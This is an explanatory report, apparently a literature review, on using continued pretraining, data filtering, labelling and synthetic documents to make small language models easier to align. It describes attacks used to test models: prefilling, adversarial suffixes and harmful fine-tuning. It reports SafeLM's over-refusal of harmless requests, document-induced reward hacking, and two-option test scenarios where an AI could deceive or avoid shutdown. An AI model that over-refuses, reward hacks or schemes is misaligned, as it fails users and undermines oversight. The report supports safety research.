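# Can continued pretraining on curated text make small language models easier to align?

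## Training stages and what it means to be easier to align

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model on additional text. As before, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies use the method to teach a general model medicine, law or a programming language. More recently, researchers have tried it for alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. They select, filter, rewrite or generate text based on how they expect it to affect the model's later behaviour, train the model on it, and then begin the usual safety training. In some tests, some kinds of curated text make small models (here, those with up to about 10 billion parameters) easier to align. The gains depend on what the text contains, when in training it is used and what training follows.

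The method began as a way to adapt models to specialist subjects. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa a second round of pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews. RoBERTa is trained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. This "domain-adaptive pretraining" improved classification in the matching field, while training on text from an unrelated field usually gave worse results than no extra training.

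### Why small models matter

Small models are cheap enough for researchers to train repeatedly. In *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, Faroz (2025) continued training a 125-million-parameter model on 400 million tokens of educational web pages, which took about three hours on three A100 graphics processors. Training from scratch costs far more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report using about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. That comes to about $40,000 at $2 an hour, the price Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use for their own estimates in *Olmo 3*. The difference is a good reason to start from an existing checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights.

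People also use small models differently from large ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 0.9B model for phones, and 3.7B and 7B models for assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware. The team also offers the two larger models as a base for others to fine-tune. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, and the developer can't control how. Safety behaviour that disappears after a few hours of further training is therefore less useful in these models than in a model offered only through a company's own interface.

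### From raw text to assistant

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the whole pipeline, because its developers published the data for every stage. The 7B version began with pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining lowers the next-token loss

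$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as these probabilities fall.

Midtraining keeps this loss but changes the text. Olmo 3 7B trained on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering and the best of the pretraining data, then on another 50 billion that included long documents. The length of the stage varies, and the 0.9B model in *K2-Horizon* had about 600 billion tokens of midtraining after 5 trillion of pretraining. Both teams included assistant-like material. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 instructions and written-out reasoning, and the K2 Team used records of AI agents at work, already in the chat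 format. The result is still a base model, one with no training objective except next-token prediction, but it has already been trained on many examples of how an assistant behaves. Any curated text a researcher adds comes on top of those examples.

Continued pretraining keeps the loss too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, write it as

$$\theta_c = \mathrm{CPT}(\theta_0, D_c, T),$$

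which means: start from the weights $\theta_0$ and train on the corpus $D_c$ for $T$ tokens. If two copies of a model share $\theta_0$, $T$ and everything that happens afterwards, any systematic difference between them comes from the corpus.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then brings in example prompts with the desired responses. The loss is almost the same again. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual adjustment, which is to leave the prompt out of the sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

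$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The step from training on documents to SFT is smaller than it sounds. The format of the text changes, and so does the part used to compute the loss. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, including about 150,000 safety examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Its loss is

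$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of SFT. The bracket measures how much training has increased the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with that copy. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy.

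In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score may have nothing to do with safety. Lu and colleagues rewarded a 1B model for finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, which also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

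SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning make up post-training. Their order is a convention, and developers of small models often change it. The K2 Team trained its 3.7B and 7B models with reinforcement learning before the main SFT stage, then added a short round of preference training because the models tended to get stuck in repetitive loops.

### Where the curated text goes in

A developer who trains from scratch can mix in curated text from the start. Tice and colleagues did this with model-written articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems. They added 5 billion tokens of these synthetic documents to 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and 500 million more to midtraining. In a cheaper variant, they added the documents only during midtraining.

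Someone without a pretraining budget can continue training a finished base model. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 455 million synthetic tokens about 265 articles and short books, mixed with some general pretraining data (called replay). They then instruction-tuned the model. They aimed to teach it facts, but the same method applies directly to documents about how an assistant should behave.

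The last option is to train an already instruction-tuned model on documents, which is called synthetic document fine-tuning. It is popular because nobody has to repeat the post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion, describes its method as mechanically equivalent to this one. The two methods do use the same loss, but they place the documents at different points in training. Documents added to an instruction-tuned model can damage its earlier safety training, and no later stage repairs the damage. When a base model is trained on the documents, safety training comes afterwards and can override what the model learned from them.

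The labels do not help much in telling these cases apart, because papers define them differently. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, reserve "continued pretraining" for the limiting case in which the model gets only specialised text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, add that midtraining continues the original run's learning-rate schedule, whereas continued pretraining does not take the original optimizer state into account. Tice and colleagues use "continued pretraining" for a final 1 billion tokens, half of them replay, which Liu and colleagues would count as midtraining. This report uses the term more broadly, for any further next-token training of an existing base model, with or without replay.

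The differences are large enough that a result from one setting may not hold in another. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, varying when they introduced specialised text and how much of the mixture it made up. A high share worked when they introduced the text early, but a lower share worked better when they introduced it late. They suggest that a network's weights become less malleable as training goes on, so that raising the share cannot make up for starting late. Lu and colleagues found something similar with safety text: a final window of 500 million tokens had a clear effect on a 1B checkpoint from early in training, but almost none on a checkpoint of the same model that had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Most base models that people download are closer to the later checkpoint.

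The ranking of methods can depend on when they are measured. In the 6.9B base models of Tice and colleagues, documents that came late in training had the largest effect, but they lost that lead after SFT and DPO. Documents spread throughout training then did best, with 13.2% misaligned choices compared with 15.2% for continued pretraining, though with one training run per condition, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

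### Four claims in one phrase

"Easier to align" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. Testing each requires comparing a model further pretrained on curated text, $\theta_c$, with a control, $\theta_w$. The fairest control is trained on the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text, because extra training changes a model whatever the text contains.

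**Better behaviour before fine-tuning.** Let $M(\theta)$ be the share of test scenarios in which a base model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, picks the misaligned option. The claim is that

$$M(\theta_w) - M(\theta_c) > 0.$$

Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces in this role. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems from the start of training lowered $M$ from 45% to 9%. Each scenario was a single question with two possible answers. Such a test cannot distinguish a change in register (the model's vocabulary and tone) from robustness (good behaviour that holds up under pressure).

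A model can also start out better aligned without responding better to training. In that experiment, post-training made the ordinary model less misaligned and the model trained on the documents slightly more misaligned. The documents had produced the gap between the two models, and it remained wide after post-training, at 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A model that starts at 9% has little room to improve, though.

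**Fewer fine-tuning examples for the same behaviour.** Let $N(\theta, q)$ be the smallest number of SFT examples that brings a model to a score $q$. The claim is that

$$N(\theta_c, q) < N(\theta_w, q).$$

Testing whether a model is easier to align takes a series of fine-tuning runs of different sizes, since a single run shows only one point on each curve. According to the survey by Tu and colleagues, making about 1% of the midtraining samples instruction data greatly reduces the amount of instruction tuning a model needs later. Results from Liu and colleagues give reason for caution. In their 1B model, a midtraining mixture with 20% code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, but a mixture with 5% instruction-style tasks left the loss on a general instruction dataset unchanged at 3.316. Both findings can be true, because a model can need fewer examples without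 ending at a lower loss. Neither finding concerns safety. Also, if the curated documents contain worked examples of the desired behaviour, some of the saving in SFT comes only from moving examples to an earlier stage.

**Wider generalisation from the same examples.** Here both models get identical fine-tuning, and the test covers behaviour that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. With $H$ as the score on that held-out behaviour, the claim is that

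$$H(\mathrm{SFT}(\theta_c)) - H(\mathrm{SFT}(\theta_w)) > 0.$$

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a clean version of this test on models above the small range, continuing from existing base checkpoints. The models assigned ships to trade routes under a fictional charter of seven rules. The documents covered all seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models learned those five fully with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (roughly 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27B Gemma model. The documents did help the models generalise, but the larger model still broke the undemonstrated rules almost half the time.

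**Less loss under later training.** A network can lose earlier behaviour when it trains on new data, the problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and refusals are among the things it can lose. Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the refusal rate after the next stage of post-training (PT),

$$E(c) = R(\theta_c^{\mathrm{SFT}}) - R(\theta_c^{\mathrm{PT}}),$$

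and protection as the erosion that the curated text prevents, $P(c) = E(w) - E(c)$. Their 1B models continued from an early checkpoint, one with ordinary web text and the other with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. After SFT the second refused no more harmful requests than the first. Then both went through the same DPO, and the web-text model lost 32.2 percentage points of refusal while the safety-text model lost 24.0, a protection of 8.2 points. A test that stopped after SFT would have found nothing.

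*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern outside safety, in models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters trained from scratch. It compares the loss on a skill just after post-training, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$, with the loss after a user fine-tunes the model further, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}$. Mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining hardly changed $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$ but lowered $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}$.

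A model could also keep its old behaviour simply by learning less of the new task. The arithmetic experiment by Lu and colleagues is evidence against that explanation. The two models reached nearly the same accuracy on greatest common divisors, 59.4% with web text and 58.7% with safety text, but refusal fell by 16.9 points with web text and 6.1 points with safety text.

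## Filtering, rewriting and labelling harmful text

The safety text that Lu and colleagues used contained harmful material along with criticism of it. Developers can also filter, rewrite or label harmful documents they find in a training corpus. Filtering deletes the documents. Rewriting uses a language model to turn each one into a new text that keeps the useful facts and explains the harm. Labelling keeps the original words and inserts a marker where they are unsafe.

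The main experiments on these methods trained models from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence about continued pretraining. The difference matters most for filtering, because someone who downloads a base model can't remove text it was already trained on and can only keep harmful documents out of the next stage. Rewriting and labelling are easier to apply, since anyone can train an existing checkpoint on rewritten or labelled documents. These documents may still have little effect on a checkpoint from late in training, as Lu and colleagues found with their safety text.

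### Deleting dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep 6.9B-parameter models ignorant of facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with extra science and instructions. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about related facts that are not dangerous in themselves.

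Their filter works in two steps. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from research papers on the topic. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus, and more than 90% of documents pass this way at almost no cost. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that a document covers the unwanted topic. If $k(d)$ is the number of listed terms in document $d$ and $s(d)$ is the classifier's estimate, the filter deletes the document when

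$$k(d) \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad s(d) > 0.0105.$$

The threshold is set low to avoid missing harmful biology texts, so the filter also deletes many harmless ones. A cruder version without the classifier deleted every document containing two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

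Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted material. O'Brien and colleagues excluded test questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models scored between 24.4% and 26.8%. Guessing gives 25%. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly fell, and they rose for some of the filtered models.

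O'Brien and colleagues also tested all four combinations of the blunt filter and the two-step filter across pretraining and midtraining, the stage closest to continued pretraining. Switching the midtraining filter changed the average score on the two biology tests by only about half a percentage point. But all four models had also had filtered pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer filters only the last 50 billion tokens, after pretraining on unfiltered web text.

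In the strongest result, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this harmful training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the harmful topics.

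This resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, though they did not test this. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did about as well as the unfiltered one when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

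None of these models went through instruction tuning, so the study measured what they knew and did not test refusals. Lacking the relevant facts makes a model safer in one respect, but not easier to align in any of the four senses set out earlier.

### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text instead of removing it. They trained 1B-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They trained each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

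Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$, Li, Chen and colleagues define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to every other. At values near 1, pushing the model along that direction also pushes it along another. In a toy transformer with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, and later training should be able to suppress it with less damage to everything else.

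The 1B models gave some support to this idea. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations to recognise toxic text were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% forum posts than for the clean one. The toxic-data model also had more attention heads with especially high accuracy. Those are the heads that matter for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing its weights. The scores below range from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

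| Step after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with toxic data was initially more toxic than the clean-data model, but became less toxic than it under every method. Steering helped most. Weak steering of the toxic-data model gave less toxic output than strong steering of the clean-data model, and did less harm to general language modelling. The gain from DPO was also large, and is more relevant here because DPO is an ordinary part of post-training. After SFT, the difference was under two points. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data and then shrank.

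Some of the gain might come from extra training, because Li, Chen and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant. The models with more toxic text therefore trained on more tokens in total, up to 25.7 billion compared with 20.1 billion. Toxicity is also mostly a matter of wording, and a model can be polite while helping with something dangerous. With strong steering, an automated attack using 200 harmful requests succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the toxic-data model. That gap of 15 requests could be due to chance.

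### Why both results can hold

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacks certain facts, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues wanted one that recognises a kind of behaviour well enough to avoid it. Technical facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work them out. But a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it can try to comply with a harmful request without knowing much about the subject.

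O'Brien and colleagues make the same distinction between knowledge and propensities. They suspect that filtering gives lasting protection only against unwanted knowledge. They tested this on two 1.7B chat models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), one trained on unfiltered web text and one on text without toxic and harmful pages. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful compliance. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for large models.

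A second experiment had a similar result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B models from scratch on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on harmful pages that a language model had rewritten or turned into refusals, introduced at different points in training. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models. It also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on the rewritten text from the start, so removing harmful pages may also have reduced its general knowledge.

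The distinction helps predict what a filter can do. Deleting virology papers should work better than deleting rude forum posts. The effect of filtering is harder to predict when the unwanted text is about AI systems, as in the filtered arm of the 6.9B study by Tice and colleagues, because stories about AI contain both facts and examples of how to behave.

### Rewriting with context

If a model needs to learn something about harmful topics, a developer can present them in a safer form. Maini and colleagues built a pretraining corpus on this principle and used it to train SafeLM, a 1.7B-parameter model, from scratch.

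The researchers first scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using a general language model with a detailed prompt and a small classifier trained on pages that GPT-4 had rated. Each page received the higher of its two scores. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful pages into several kinds of new text.

The largest set, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens. It restates the content of harmful pages and explains what is wrong or dangerous in it, in 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures. One original page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a few lines of website text and no comment. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism, so the model learns the historical fact together with a judgement.

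For pages with a score of 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues also generated dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative. They replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model would not tie refusal to a single format. A third set, Moral Education, consists of these dialogues rewritten as articles about the ethical point involved.

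The dialogues are examples of refusal, which a model would normally see during SFT. Some of SafeLM's safety may therefore come from much more refusal training than usual, rather than from learning about harm in context.

Maini and colleagues report that the share of successful attacks on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general benchmarks. This is the combined effect of several measures, including filtering, rewritten pages, refusals, moral articles and safety labels, so we can't tell from it how much the rewriting contributed.

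Later tests by another group were less favourable. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) compared SafeLM with an ordinary 1.7B model that had normal safety fine-tuning. Both refused almost all direct harmful requests. Under prefilling, an attack that supplies the first few words of the model's reply, SafeLM produced harmful content in 60.9% of cases and the ordinary model in 64.2%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both were above 75%. The comparison is loose because SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining and a different fine-tuning recipe. Even so, a model with safety built into its pretraining should have done better.

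SafeLM also refused too often. It gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for the other model. It declined to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, saying the style was not culturally appropriate, and it refused to help with an advertisement for nappies. A model trained on huge numbers of refusals can learn to refuse harmless requests too, and this can make it look safer if attack success is the only measure.

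Rewriting can also aim to mislead the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false details and mixed the results into midtraining, a late stage of training, hoping to make their filtered models even more ignorant of the unwanted topic. This did not work, and in some tests the models' scores on that topic went up. They suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. They also note that they rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods were not consistent across papers. Anyone who writes synthetic documents for continued pretraining faces the same risk.

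### Labelling

Korbak and colleagues tried labelling pretraining text in 2023, before SafeLM, using models of about 100 million parameters. They scored text by how well it matched human preferences and trained the models to predict text conditional on the score. A user can then ask for text with a good score. According to Maini and colleagues, this method gave less toxic output than fine-tuning did. It is appealing because the model still learns from the bad text, but as an example of something bad.

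Another 2023 method, from Prabhumoye and colleagues, puts a plain sentence before each text saying whether the text is toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues used it as a comparison for their 1B models. It cut the toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another. These labels depend on the prompt, since the user has to ask for non-toxic text.

For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful pages, so that the model would connect the marker with harm. While the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam checks several possible continuations and drops those likely to be followed by the marker. The method depends on SafeBeam, which anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out.

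Li, Tang and colleagues designed Safety Reflection Pretraining so that its labels would work with ordinary text generation. A program splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters judges each passage, and the program inserts the verdict directly after it, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an unsafe verdict, the program also adds an end-of-text marker. The model is trained on this text by next-token prediction, so it learns to generate a verdict after each passage it writes and to stop if the verdict is unsafe.

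#### A small medical world

Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial setting called MedSafetyWorld to compare labelling with filtering and rewriting. It has 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them dangerous. Forward training sentences go from a compound to its effect, and reverse sentences go from an effect to a compound that causes it. Only reverse sentences about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they tell the reader how to hurt someone. Forward sentences about dangerous effects count as acceptable because a patient may want to know about side effects.

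The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned them to answer normal questions and refuse harmful ones. All of the models learned to refuse direct requests, but they responded differently to attacks.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling succeeds | Attack succeeds after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
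| Delete harmful sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful sentences | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete every sentence about a dangerous outcome | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Delete harmful sentences and add safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Filtering failed because the model could infer the missing answers. It had learned from cause-to-effect sentences that a certain compound causes heart failure, and from harmless examples how to go from an effect back to its cause. By combining the two, it could produce the forbidden answer even though no sentence in the training text contains it.

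This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, which deleted whole documents about its topic and so removed the facts in both directions. The closest equivalent in MedSafetyWorld, deleting every sentence about a dangerous outcome, also worked. But accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, while the model with safety labels reached 75.0%. Part of that fall comes from the test itself, because some of the legitimate questions ask about dangerous side effects and the filter had deleted the answers. The loss still matters, because a medical assistant that can't warn about side effects is not much use.

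The poor result for rewriting deserves less weight because the rewritten sentences followed a template that described the outcome as dangerous. A template in an artificial world can't represent SafeWeb's hundred billion tokens of varied explanation.

#### Results at 1.7 billion parameters

In a more realistic test, Li, Tang and colleagues trained 1.7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then ran SFT on a public instruction dataset that includes safety examples. Their full method also labelled the fine-tuning data, with one label on the user's request and others throughout the response. To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning labels, the researchers tested every combination of labelled and unlabelled data across the two stages. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful content. An adversarial suffix is a string that an automated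 attack adds to a request, and the two suffix columns use different sets of harmful requests.

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in SFT | Prefilling | Suffix, DirectHarm4 | Suffix, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from adding labels in supervised fine-tuning, which cut the success rate of prefilling from 64.2% to 17.7% with no change to pretraining. Adding labels in pretraining as well lowered it to 7.5%. This further drop is good evidence that pretraining text can make a small model easier to align, because the same kind of fine-tuning worked better on the model pretrained with labels. MedSafetyWorld shows a larger effect of the same kind. Prefilling succeeded 44.2% of the time with labels only in fine-tuning, and 7.6%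 of the time with labels in pretraining too.

Using labels only in pretraining gave no benefit after SFT, and on one test the model did much worse than the one trained without any labels. Before any fine-tuning, the base model trained with labels had completed 2.9% of harmful prompts in a harmful way, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. This advantage disappeared because SFT on responses without labels taught the model a format in which it no longer assessed its own output. A developer who trains a base model on labelled text would have to control the fine-tuning as well.

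The pretraining labels seem to have made the model better at recognising unsafe responses. In a classification test, the model with labels in both pretraining and SFT caught 91.2% of them, compared with 80.4% for the model with labels only in SFT, though it raised slightly more false alarms. It was also less likely to stop labelling under attack. More frequent labels helped 360M models resist prefilling, which succeeded 21.2% of the time with a label every 100 words and 33.0% with one every 1,000 words.

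Unlike SafeLM, the labelled model did not become overcautious. It gave helpful answers to 96.0% of ordinary requests, slightly more than the model without labels, and its general benchmark scores were about the same.

For larger models, Li, Tang and colleagues suggest labelling only a later part of the pretraining text to save money. They did not test this, although it would be the version of their method closest to continued pretraining. They report a labelling rate of about 3,200 H200 hours per 100 billion tokens, so a corpus of 1 billion tokens would take only about 32 hours on one H200.

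Li, Tang and colleagues' method is weakest when someone else later fine-tunes the model. They designed it for a company that keeps control of its model and offers fine-tuning as a service. In their tests, the company mixes about 30 of its own labelled examples into the customer's data and makes every reply begin with a safety verdict. Under those conditions, attacks never succeeded after fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, and succeeded 7.0% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without the two precautions, the rates rose to 20.8% and 79.5%. People who download a small model have no reason to take either precaution, and fine-tuning soon removes the model's habit of checking itself. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted harmful fine-tuning for much longer because an attacker had to teach them the missing facts, rather than just remove a habit.

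## Documents that show AI systems behaving well

Filtering, rewriting and labelling all start from harmful text already in a corpus. Another approach is to add text in which AI systems face a temptation or a conflict and behave well. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, so when it is prompted to act as an AI assistant, it has to predict how one would act. It can base that prediction only on its training text, which includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models.

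In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) warned that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself, a problem known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner proposed filtering out such text and giving more weight to positive text.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an early, suggestive experiment. A model was fine-tuned on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. In the article, Turner still calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical". A science-fiction writer objected in the comments that an AI has reasons to seek power whatever it has read, because power helps with almost any goal.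 Training text and these reasons could both contribute to misalignment, in which case better text would remove only part of the problem.

Hu, Wright and colleagues ran a more direct test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task while defeating its purpose. The researchers continued training existing pretrained models, whose sizes Anthropic did not give, on one of two sets of documents. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as a habitual reward hacker, and the other described it as never reward hacking. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model, the negative documents raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the positive ones lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed the worst effects and greatly weakened the others.

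### The experiment at 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled study of the wider hypothesis in January 2026. They trained four 6.9B-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems in these documents behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

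The filter used a list of terms to delete any document that contained a phrase such as "large language models" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It caught all 230 discussions of misbehaving AI in a hand-labelled sample, and removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Some of the removed documents were harmless, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. The researchers replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the rest of the corpus.

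The test of behaviour has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on published writing about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 draw on articles, blog posts and podcasts, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The misaligned action always offers the model some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

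For each article question, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 synthetic documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it took the misaligned one. The documents included research papers, news stories, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The models were instructed to explain why the AI chose its action and rejected the alternative, without repeating the answer options word for word. In one positive example, an AI that checks code finds a security flaw and reports it, even though the report will trigger an audit of its own work. Generating the documents cost about $500 per billion tokens.

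This is close to teaching to the test, so Tice and colleagues generated no documents from the textbook questions and used those questions to check whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told in the prompt that it was an AI.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
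| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Positive documents worked far better than filtering. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, but the small harm from negative documents did not. The textbook questions are a weak test of generalisation because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and both cover similar subjects, such as deception and power-seeking.

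The 45% should also be read cautiously, because guessing would give 50%. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias of this kind. Some of its misaligned choices may therefore reflect a small model's difficulty with multiple-choice questions. If so, part of the drop to 9% came from the model learning which answer was expected.

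The questions have clear intended answers. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The second result shows that a model can score perfectly in either direction just by recognising which answer is expected. A few questions are debatable. In one, the answer marked as aligned has the AI share safety information through a channel it has no permission to use.

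### Continued pretraining on one billion tokens

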